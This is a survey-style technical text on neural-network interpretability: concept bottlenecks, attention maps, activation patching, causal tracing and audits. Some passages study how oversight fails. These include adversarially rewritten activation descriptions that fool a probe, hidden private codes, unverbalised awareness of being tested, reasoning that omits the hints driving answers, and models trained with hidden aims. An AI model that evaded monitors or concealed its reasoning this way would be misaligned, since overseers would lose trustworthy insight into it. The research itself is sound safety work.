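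A separately trained probe can check a specific claim in a description, but only about a concept someone has already chosen. In a small language model, such a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Dingeto raised this to 0.96 by training the model to keep the chosen content easy to read from its activations. When an adversary rewrote the descriptions to be false but still allow accurate reconstruction of the activations, the probe scored 0.95 on the model with this extra training and 0.51, about chance, on the model without it. A second reconstructor, trained separately from the first, can reveal private codes, in which false wording carries information that only the original describer and reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in artificial settings, but paraphrasing tests on the released systems have shown little sign of them.

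Claims about what a model believes or intends can't be checked against a text, so the best evidence comes from interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. The poem ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

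The team also tested whether the descriptions changed when the situation did. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. Steering Claude towards or away from awareness of testing moved the rate in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. On seven of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, although Claude never mentioned it in writing. In a blackmail test, however, the descriptions showed it less often than Claude's written reasoning did, partly because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long transcript. A description that mentions testing is therefore decent evidence that the model suspects a test, but the model may also suspect one when the description doesn't mention it.

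## Latent representations made readable during training

Probes and sparse autoencoders work with whatever representation training produced. Developers can instead train a network so that a layer is easier to read. The most direct way is to specify which concepts the layer should represent.

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts:

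c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here g turns an image x into scores for a list of named concepts, and f predicts the answer y from those scores alone. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the answer. Training both parts together minimises

L = L_y + λ·Σ_j L_j

where L_y is the error in the answer, L_j is the error on concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues also trained the parts separately, with f learning either from the true concept labels or from g's predictions.

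"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh et al., 2020) used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of bird.

| Training | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, f learns from true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Separate, f learns from predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
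| Together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on x-rays. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the x-ray list probably left out little that was relevant to it.

A user can correct the network by changing a concept score. Suppose f computes the grade as narrowing + 0.5·spurs, and g gives narrowing a score of 1 and spurs a score of 2, so the grade is 2. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade falls to 1. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true labels, fixing two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a model trained with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error, because its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after and f computed less accurate grades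 from the true values.

### Leakage through the bottleneck

Concept scores can also carry information unrelated to their names. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g to score "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct label for both concepts was always "no", so the labels couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each score depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary for that digit, so it carries some information about the image's shape.

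In this experiment g never saw the odd-or-even task, so hiding the task from g doesn't prevent leakage. Adding a spare unlabelled neuron and removing correlations between concepts also failed. In one test the answer depended on three independent properties, but the bottleneck had labels for only two. The true values of those two give an AUROC of 0.875, and the network reached 0.999, so it had passed the third property through the other two scores. A spare neuron did not reliably pick up the missing property. Removing correlations failed because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, although x determines x².

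Leakage makes explanations misleading, since an arthritis grade attributed to bone spurs may depend on something else in the "bone spur" score. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. Accurate concept scores can still leak, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). It proposes predicting the answer from only the least relevant concepts as a better check than accuracy. If the learned scores predict the answer better than the true concept labels do, they are leaking.

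However, preventing all leakage may be undesirable, because a predictor restricted to the bottleneck can be much less accurate (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026).

### Bottlenecks in language models

Researchers have only recently begun to build language models around explicit concepts, as *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes. Some systems use a language model only for the second part, f. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model with fixed weights reads the predicted concepts and chooses the answer, so users can add or remove concepts as well as correct them. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. Adding one concept from the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on images from the 20 most often misclassified classes, but this test is generous because the researchers used the correct class to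 choose the concept.

A model that writes general text needs far more concepts than anyone can list. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add an unlabelled pathway for whatever the named concepts miss. Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs, has such a pathway. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split its last latent representation into three parts:

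h = k + u + r

The vector k is the sum of the directions of more than 33,000 named concepts, each multiplied by its strength. The vector u is the same kind of sum for a larger set of unnamed concepts, and r is the remainder. Because the unembedding is linear, the score of every possible next word is also a sum of three parts, one each from k, u and r.

The split is always exact because r is defined as what the concepts leave over. The important quantity is the share of the score that comes from named concepts. If named concepts contribute 5, unnamed ones 4 and the remainder r 1, the developers' measure of concept contribution is 0.9, but only half of the score can be explained in words. The developers randomly dropped r during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

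Madsen and colleagues also tried to limit leakage. They sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels during training, and they penalised correlation between k and u. The penalty may not be enough, since uncorrelated representations still leaked in the digit experiments.

Users can also steer the model with its concept directions. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, so the developers limited the subtraction to words that the concept promotes.

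On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In smaller models, the performance loss from the concept layer did not grow as compute increased a thousandfold. This is the best evidence so far that a bottleneck can work in a general language model, although it comes from the model's maker. The bottleneck explains only the final step, not how the layers below it computed each concept.

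### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains an answer by pointing to examples. It learns a set of vectors p_j, called prototypes, and scores each class by how close the input's latent representation h is to them:

score = Σ_j w_j · similarity(h, p_j)

Developers can show each prototype as the training example nearest to it, so the explanation takes the form "this bird looks like that one". An input's similarities to the prototypes are part of the computation, as concepts are in a concept bottleneck, but nobody has to label concepts.

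Prototype explanations can mislead because users judge similarity from the pictures, while the network compares vectors. If two photographs show birds with red beaks, a user will probably assume that the beaks explain the match, but the vectors may be close because both backgrounds are blurred and green. Räuker and colleagues, who class prototype networks as self-explaining models, cite evidence that explanations from such models can be unfaithful or vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. A researcher could test the beak explanation by recolouring the beak and checking whether the similarity falls.

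Developers have extended the idea beyond images. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) adds prototype layers to networks that process graphs, such as the bonds in a molecule. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 model by Ley and colleagues in which a prototype layer links outputs to training data. Steerling-8B also retrieves similar training text, but its developers say that similarity does not mean the text caused the output.

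### Disentanglement without labels

Unsupervised disentanglement aims for a representation in which each number tracks one factor of the data, such as an object's size or position, without anyone labelling the factors. A common method, the β-VAE, trains an encoder to turn each image x into a probability distribution over a few latent numbers z, and a decoder to rebuild the image from a sample of them. It minimises

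L = reconstruction error + β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a fixed one in which the latent numbers are independent. The KL term is zero when the two are equal. Raising β above 1 limits how much z can record about each image and pushes the latent numbers towards independence. The hope is that independent numbers will match the independent factors in the world.

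Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this hope has no basis without further assumptions. Suppose that size s and position t vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. Define two new numbers:

a = (s + t)/√2, b = (s − t)/√2

The variables a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that first converts a and b back into s and t produces the same images, each as often as before. But changing only the size changes both a and b, so this representation is completely entangled. A method given only images cannot distinguish between the two representations. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors and to distributions other than bell curves.

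Extra information can help distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose a researcher knows that two images show objects of the same size in different positions. Between these images, one number changes in the first description and both change in the second, so requiring only one number to change rules out a and b. Locatello and colleagues suggest such groupings, the order of frames in a video, and interaction with the environment as promising sources of information. Assumptions about how factors combine can also help. A classical result is that independent factors can be recovered from data that mix them linearly, if the factors don't follow bell curves.

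Real images might still have enough structure for disentanglement methods to work, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. They also found no evidence that more disentangled representations reliably let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. The section on interpretability by design in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues mostly covers kinds of sparse training instead.

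### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses no concepts at all. For each training image x with label y, the procedure searches for the small change δ that most increases the loss, and then trains the network on the altered image:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the list of weights and biases, and ε limits the size of the change.

Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that feature synthesis works better on networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. This is probably because ordinary classifiers use patterns that people can't see. Suppose a classifier can identify dogs with 99% accuracy from a faint pattern of brightness, and with 95% accuracy from the shape of the ears. The pattern adds 0.02 to certain pixels in photographs of dogs and subtracts 0.02 from the same pixels in other photographs. An attack that can change each pixel by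 0.04 can reverse the pattern but can't reshape an ear, so a network trained under this attack has to learn to use the ears. A search for images that excite its neurons then has to produce something like an ear, because faint noise no longer has much effect on them.

In the same example, accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 99% to 95%. Räuker and colleagues explain that robustness may conflict with accuracy because the patterns that training removes were useful.

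### Models that explain themselves in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The 2022 survey counts explanations elicited from language models among self-explaining methods, but this text is an output, and a person who reads it has not examined any internal part of the model. The text can still be part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it generates the next ones. Whether it works as a transparency method depends on how well it meets the survey's criteria that an explanation be explicit, faithful and stable.

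Written reasoning is usually explicit and easy to follow, but its faithfulness is harder to establish. In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

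Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models not trained to reason.

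*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The objection is fair because any short explanation leaves things out, but an auditor is still misled if the omitted hint decided the answer. Barez and colleagues give an example of such an omission. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how, it described carrying the one.

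Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see how the model continues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changes a step from "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12". If the model continues with 12, its conclusion depends on the written step. If it continues with 8 without comment, it got the number some other way. It may also correct the error openly. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task, but models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

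These limits matter because people already rely on such explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning, and 21.7% of the papers relied on that reasoning in their method or safety argument.

Stability means that similar inputs should get consistent explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a failure that can occur without a planted hint, in which a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning for each. Someone who saw only one of the answers might have no reason to doubt it.

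## How explanations go wrong and how they are tested

An explanation drawn from inside a network can mislead as easily as one the network writes. Räuker and colleagues wrote in 2022 that transparency methods generate hypotheses, which researchers too often present as conclusions. For example, if the image synthesized for a neuron looks like a dog, the neuron may detect dogs, but someone still has to derive a prediction from this hypothesis and test it. Räuker and colleagues add that a successful test supports the explanation only for the kind of data used in the test.

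### The charge that the field was unproductive

The survey called the state of the field "largely unproductive", for three main reasons. One was that many papers showed only a method's best results. This makes methods look better than they are and favours those that can explain only simple parts of a network. For example, a method that assigns each concept to one neuron can do well on chosen neurons but cannot describe a concept spread over several. Räuker and colleagues therefore asked researchers to test methods on random or deliberately difficult tasks and to report the failures.

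Critics also objected that researchers often tested methods on small networks doing easy tasks. Capsule networks, which use a group of neurons for each feature, were readable and did very well on handwritten digits, but by 2022 they had not been competitive on anything harder than small photographs. Their last objection was that engineers rarely used transparency methods to evaluate or repair real systems.

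These reasons show that the field had produced few tools, not that it had learned little. Räuker and colleagues valued some exploratory work and said that several techniques had proved useful for debugging. The complaint about a lack of practical uses has also weakened since then, as Google has deployed probes and Anthropic has used descriptions of activations to trace unwanted answers in Russian to faulty training data. On cherry-picking, Lindsey and colleagues at least reported that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

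The complaint about hypotheses is less outdated. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that the field still lacks a general logic for moving from results to claims about mechanisms. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much attention each word received, but the attention layer's output also depends on each word's value. If a classifier of film reviews gives most of its attention to "brilliant", that doesn't prove the word made it label the review positive. Suppose three words have values 2, 2 and 0. Attention shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 1.8, and so do shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, although the two maps highlight different words. If the third word gets a share of 0.8, the map highlights it most, but it adds nothing to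 the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers and question-answering models. The weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and very different weights could produce the same predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) tested the narrower claim that attention weights show how important the representations entering the attention layer are to the model's output. It erased some of these representations and found that attention was only a noisy predictor even of their importance.

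Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the result about correlation, partly because the other measures of importance agreed well with each other. That agreement may not be typical, since *Order in the Court* (2021) describes explanation methods as prone to disagreement. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative attention shares separately for each text, without finding a trained network that would produce them. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens, and the classifier reduced them to a single score, so many different sets of shares could give the same answer.

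Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words:

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ·(difference in attention)

This worked on all four datasets, so a network's predictions can be compatible with more than one attention map. They then tested whether the shares contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

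| Source of the shares | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention shares helped on every dataset, so they indicate which words matter for the task. The alternative shares were much worse on three of the four datasets. But this doesn't show that the original network reached its answers through the words it attended to most. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and their results support attention maps mainly as plausible explanations.

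The simplest control is to give every word equal attention weight. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score (0.964 to 0.960 on one, 0.942 to 0.934 on the other), so the attention map could hardly explain the network's success on them.

Another control is to compare failures with successes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that sometimes used a word it had been told not to use. The forbidden word received a larger average share than "Do not" both when the model failed (0.011 versus 0.006) and when it obeyed (0.012 versus 0.006), so this gap doesn't explain the failures.

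### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a convincing but incomplete explanation.

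Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random direction in the layer, and which contained random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the random sets. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

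Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar representations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the representation space. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together, and so alike. In another dataset, a different group of similar sentences is farthest along the same direction.

They also looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. They found such trends for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one set of Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a trend in both. If the trends in the two datasets were unrelated, we would expect about 6%.

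Checking a second dataset would have exposed the mistake about neuron 221, and checking random directions would have shown that a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron is special. The result casts less doubt on work on MLP neurons, because the "neurons" here are coordinates of BERT's final output, where there is less reason to expect single coordinates to have a meaning. In the image network that Bau and colleagues rotated, neurons matched concepts much better than random directions did.

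### Patching that opens an unused path

Changing an activation gives causal evidence, but it can also make the network work in a way it normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patching along a single direction v of length one:

h_patched = h + [(h′ − h)·v]·v

Here h is the activation on the current input and h′ is the activation on another input. Their smallest example has three hidden values and simply copies its input x:

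h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The signal passes through h3. The output ignores h1, and h2 could affect the output but is always zero. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
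| h1 and h2 in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching h3, although neither h1 nor h2 carries the signal in normal use. The two inputs differ along h1, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in h2. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that h1 and h2 carry the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They looked for a direction that encodes the position of the names, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The layer's 3,072 hidden neurons feed an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output, like h1. The next table shows how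 much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, which suggests that the model uses the direction there. In the MLP layer, the effect mostly disappeared without the ineffective part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer.

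In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a single direction that removes almost half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

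Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the small example, removing the ineffective part of h3 leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this vector is shorter. If we rescale it to length one, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has only one output. The small example therefore can't show whether the test works.

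Patching the whole layer is the more persuasive control because it uses a complete set of activations that the model actually produces. It could still miss two signals that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect to find such directions in many MLP layers, and each layer would need its own cancelling pair.

### Readable features in random networks

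Sparse autoencoders can produce readable features even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the feature fired. At the largest model size, scores on this test overlapped for trained and random networks. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were often similar too.

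A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires only on "dog", and a language model can describe that feature perfectly. To check this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave every token a fresh random starting vector, so that repeats of the same word had nothing in common. The description scores then fell to about chance.

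Features in the later layers of the trained networks did fire on a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The scores also differed more clearly between trained and random networks in small models, as Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. So the result doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless, but a high average score is still poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend always comparing the scores with those from a randomized copy of the model.

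### Facts edited away from where tracing finds them

Researchers often test a claim about where a network stores something by changing that part. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, edits a fact in a language model by adding a rank-one piece to the output matrix of one MLP layer. They chose the layer with causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
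2. Add noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
3. Restore the saved activations at one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

In this example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%.

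*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had learned. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

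One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This also weakens the original argument, because a successful edit can't confirm that a layer stores a fact if edits to nearly any other layer succeed too. Hase and colleagues also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. Tracing results were related to success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

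Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with changes along one direction of the MLP activations. These changes almost completely stopped working when they removed the part of that direction that has no direct effect on the layer's output. The edits may therefore work by activating a path the model does not normally use, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

Later results vary with the model and the wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words. Across layers, tracing scores correlated strongly with editing success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33), where editing worked over a wider range of layers. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts, so it may find where a model recalls a fact without showing where to edit it. These correlations compare layers, whereas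 Hase and colleagues also compared individual facts within a layer.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three wordings was used. Three prompts are a small sample, but rewording the prompt is an easy check to make before claiming that a fact is in a particular layer. To test whether an edit supports that claim, researchers should also edit layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

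### Several explanations for one network

Two different explanations of the same network can also both pass every test. The exclusive-or network computes h1 − 2·h2, where h1 counts the active inputs and h2 detects that both are on. We can regroup this as (h1 − h2) − h2. On the four possible inputs, h1 − h2 is 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is the "or" function. We can therefore describe the network as subtracting a correction from a count, or as subtracting "and" from "or".

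Ablation doesn't easily distinguish the two explanations. On the input (1, 1), removing h2 while keeping the count at 2 gives an output of 2, as the first explanation predicts. Removing h2 while keeping "or" at 1 gives an output of 1, as the second predicts. Both predictions are correct because the two experiments hold different quantities fixed. The non-linear function acts on h1 and h2 separately, which is a reason to prefer the first explanation, but there is no comparable reason to prefer particular coordinates in a transformer's residual stream.

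The problem also arises for sparse autoencoders. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Leask and others as evidence that autoencoder features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. They also cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which individual features changed between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Claims about such subspaces are therefore safer than claims about individual features. Similarly, the algorithm a circuit implements can be more stable than the circuit's components.

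Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis too. A researcher should state what operation a part performs, then look for an experiment for which rival explanations predict different results. The experiment might check whether intermediate values change or stay the same as each explanation predicts. A change in the final answer is less informative, partly because other components may compensate for an ablation.

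If two explanations predict the same behaviour on all relevant inputs, an engineer can use either one to predict failures. The choice between them may still matter, because they may imply different repairs and give different predictions on inputs that nobody has tested.

### Tests with known answers

Most of these failures went unnoticed at first because researchers had no correct explanation to compare theirs with. Räuker and colleagues therefore favoured benchmarks in which one person plants a flaw in a network and others use transparency methods to find it. For example, someone could train an image classifier to answer "ostrich" whenever a small yellow square appears in a corner. A method succeeds if it helps people find the square, regardless of how convincing its pictures look.

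Finding a planted flaw is a harder test than recognising one. If the testers know about the yellow square, they can label images with and without it and train a probe. An auditor who doesn't know about it has to work out what to look for, and any method based on a dataset will miss the square if no image in the dataset contains one. Räuker and colleagues thought methods that synthesize inputs might be especially useful here.

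The same idea works for circuits (the MIB benchmark includes a model with a known circuit) and for hidden knowledge or aims in language models. When Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on models with secrets, plain prompting beat every interpretability method on one kind of secret. Comparing transparency methods only with one another would have missed this. A fair test needs to include auditors who have the same time and compute but no access to the model's internals.

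The tools used in a benchmark can also leak its answer. In the audits of Claude Haiku 3.5, agents with a sparse autoencoder found the hidden aim only when the autoencoder's training text included the documents used to plant that aim. The people who prepare the tools should therefore not know what the planted flaw is, or at least should not use the data that created it.

Some of the networks should have no planted flaw. Suppose an auditor examines ten networks, five of them flawed, and reports the right flaw in all five but also reports a flaw in each of the others. Half of the reports are false alarms, and in practice developers would have to investigate all ten.

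Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that creates them is often narrow and may leave an unusually clear trace. Räuker and colleagues therefore also wanted researchers to look for unknown problems in real systems. Nobody knows the answer in advance in those cases, but separate evidence can sometimes confirm a finding, as the faulty training data did for the Russian answers.

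## Which methods have been tried on which architectures

Researchers developed most transparency methods on convolutional image classifiers and transformer language models. Other networks generate images, control robots or analyze genomes, and a future architecture may replace the transformer. Whether a method also works on these networks depends partly on what it requires of them.

### What each method requires

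A probe needs activations and labels, a sparse autoencoder needs only activations, and singular value decomposition needs only a weight matrix. Every neural network has activations and weights, so these methods run on any architecture. Ablation is almost as general, because a program that runs a network can also change a value inside it.

Feature synthesis changes an input in small steps. This works for pixels, whose values can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but not for text, because no word lies between "dog" and "cat". A search over text has to swap whole tokens instead, as Ben Thompson and colleagues did for the language model Phi-2 in 2024. Vision transformers take pixels as input, so feature synthesis works on them. In 2022, Amin Ghiasi and colleagues used it to generate images for the models' MLP neurons.

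Attention maps are computed from attention heads, which Mamba, a recurrent language model from 2023, doesn't have. However, Ameen Ali and colleagues derived a similar map from the way Mamba passes information between tokens.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to an early layer, so every layer must use vectors of the same size and roughly the same coordinates. Layers that add to a shared residual stream meet this condition, but AlexNet's layers don't because they differ in size. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) point out that the tuned lens depends on this additive design, not on attention. The tuned lens was partly inspired by 2016 work in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image network.

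Patching works on mixture-of-experts models, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose a router scores one expert at 2.1 and another at 2.0, and sends the token to the higher-scoring one. If a patch in an earlier layer lowers the first score by 0.2, the token goes to the other expert. The output then changes because of both the patch's direct effect and the switch in experts. A researcher could hold the routing fixed, but the resulting circuit would not explain why the token went to those experts. Barez and colleagues add that a layer can contain 256 experts or more, which gives a circuit search far more paths to consider.

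Some methods also depend on how a model produces its output. Many experiments on language models measure the probability of the next token. Diffusion language models fill in many positions over several steps, so researchers have to choose another measure.

### From image classifiers to image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the other network tries to tell generated images from photographs. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) adapted network dissection to generators trained on pictures of rooms and churches.

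Dissection needs labelled pixels, which newly generated images lack. GAN Dissection therefore used a segmentation network to label the images, so the network's mistakes affect every score. One neuron in a dining-room generator matched tables with an intersection over union of 0.34, and 31 of the 512 neurons in its layer matched tables or their parts. In a living-room generator, almost no neurons in the first layer matched an object, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and those from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. This is roughly the reverse of the order in a classifier, where objects are matched mostly in the later layers.

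Interventions are easier to interpret in a generator because their effects appear in the picture. To measure the effect of a set of neurons on trees, Bau, Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of each image:

effect = (share of pixels showing trees, neurons forced on) − (share showing trees, neurons forced off)

If trees cover 30% of the pixels in one version and 5% in the other, the effect is 0.25, before a correction for how common trees are. Most objects depend on several neurons, so an optimizer searched for the set of neurons with the largest effect.

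Switching off 20 neurons in an image generator removed most of the people, curtains and windows from its conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned that conference rooms always contain chairs. Other neurons might also have drawn the chairs, just as backup heads in GPT-2 small take over when other heads are ablated. Ablating larger sets of neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

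Artificially activating the neurons for doors added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but never to the sky or trees. Later layers evidently suppress the signal where a door would be out of place, which an engineer would not have predicted from the label "door" alone.

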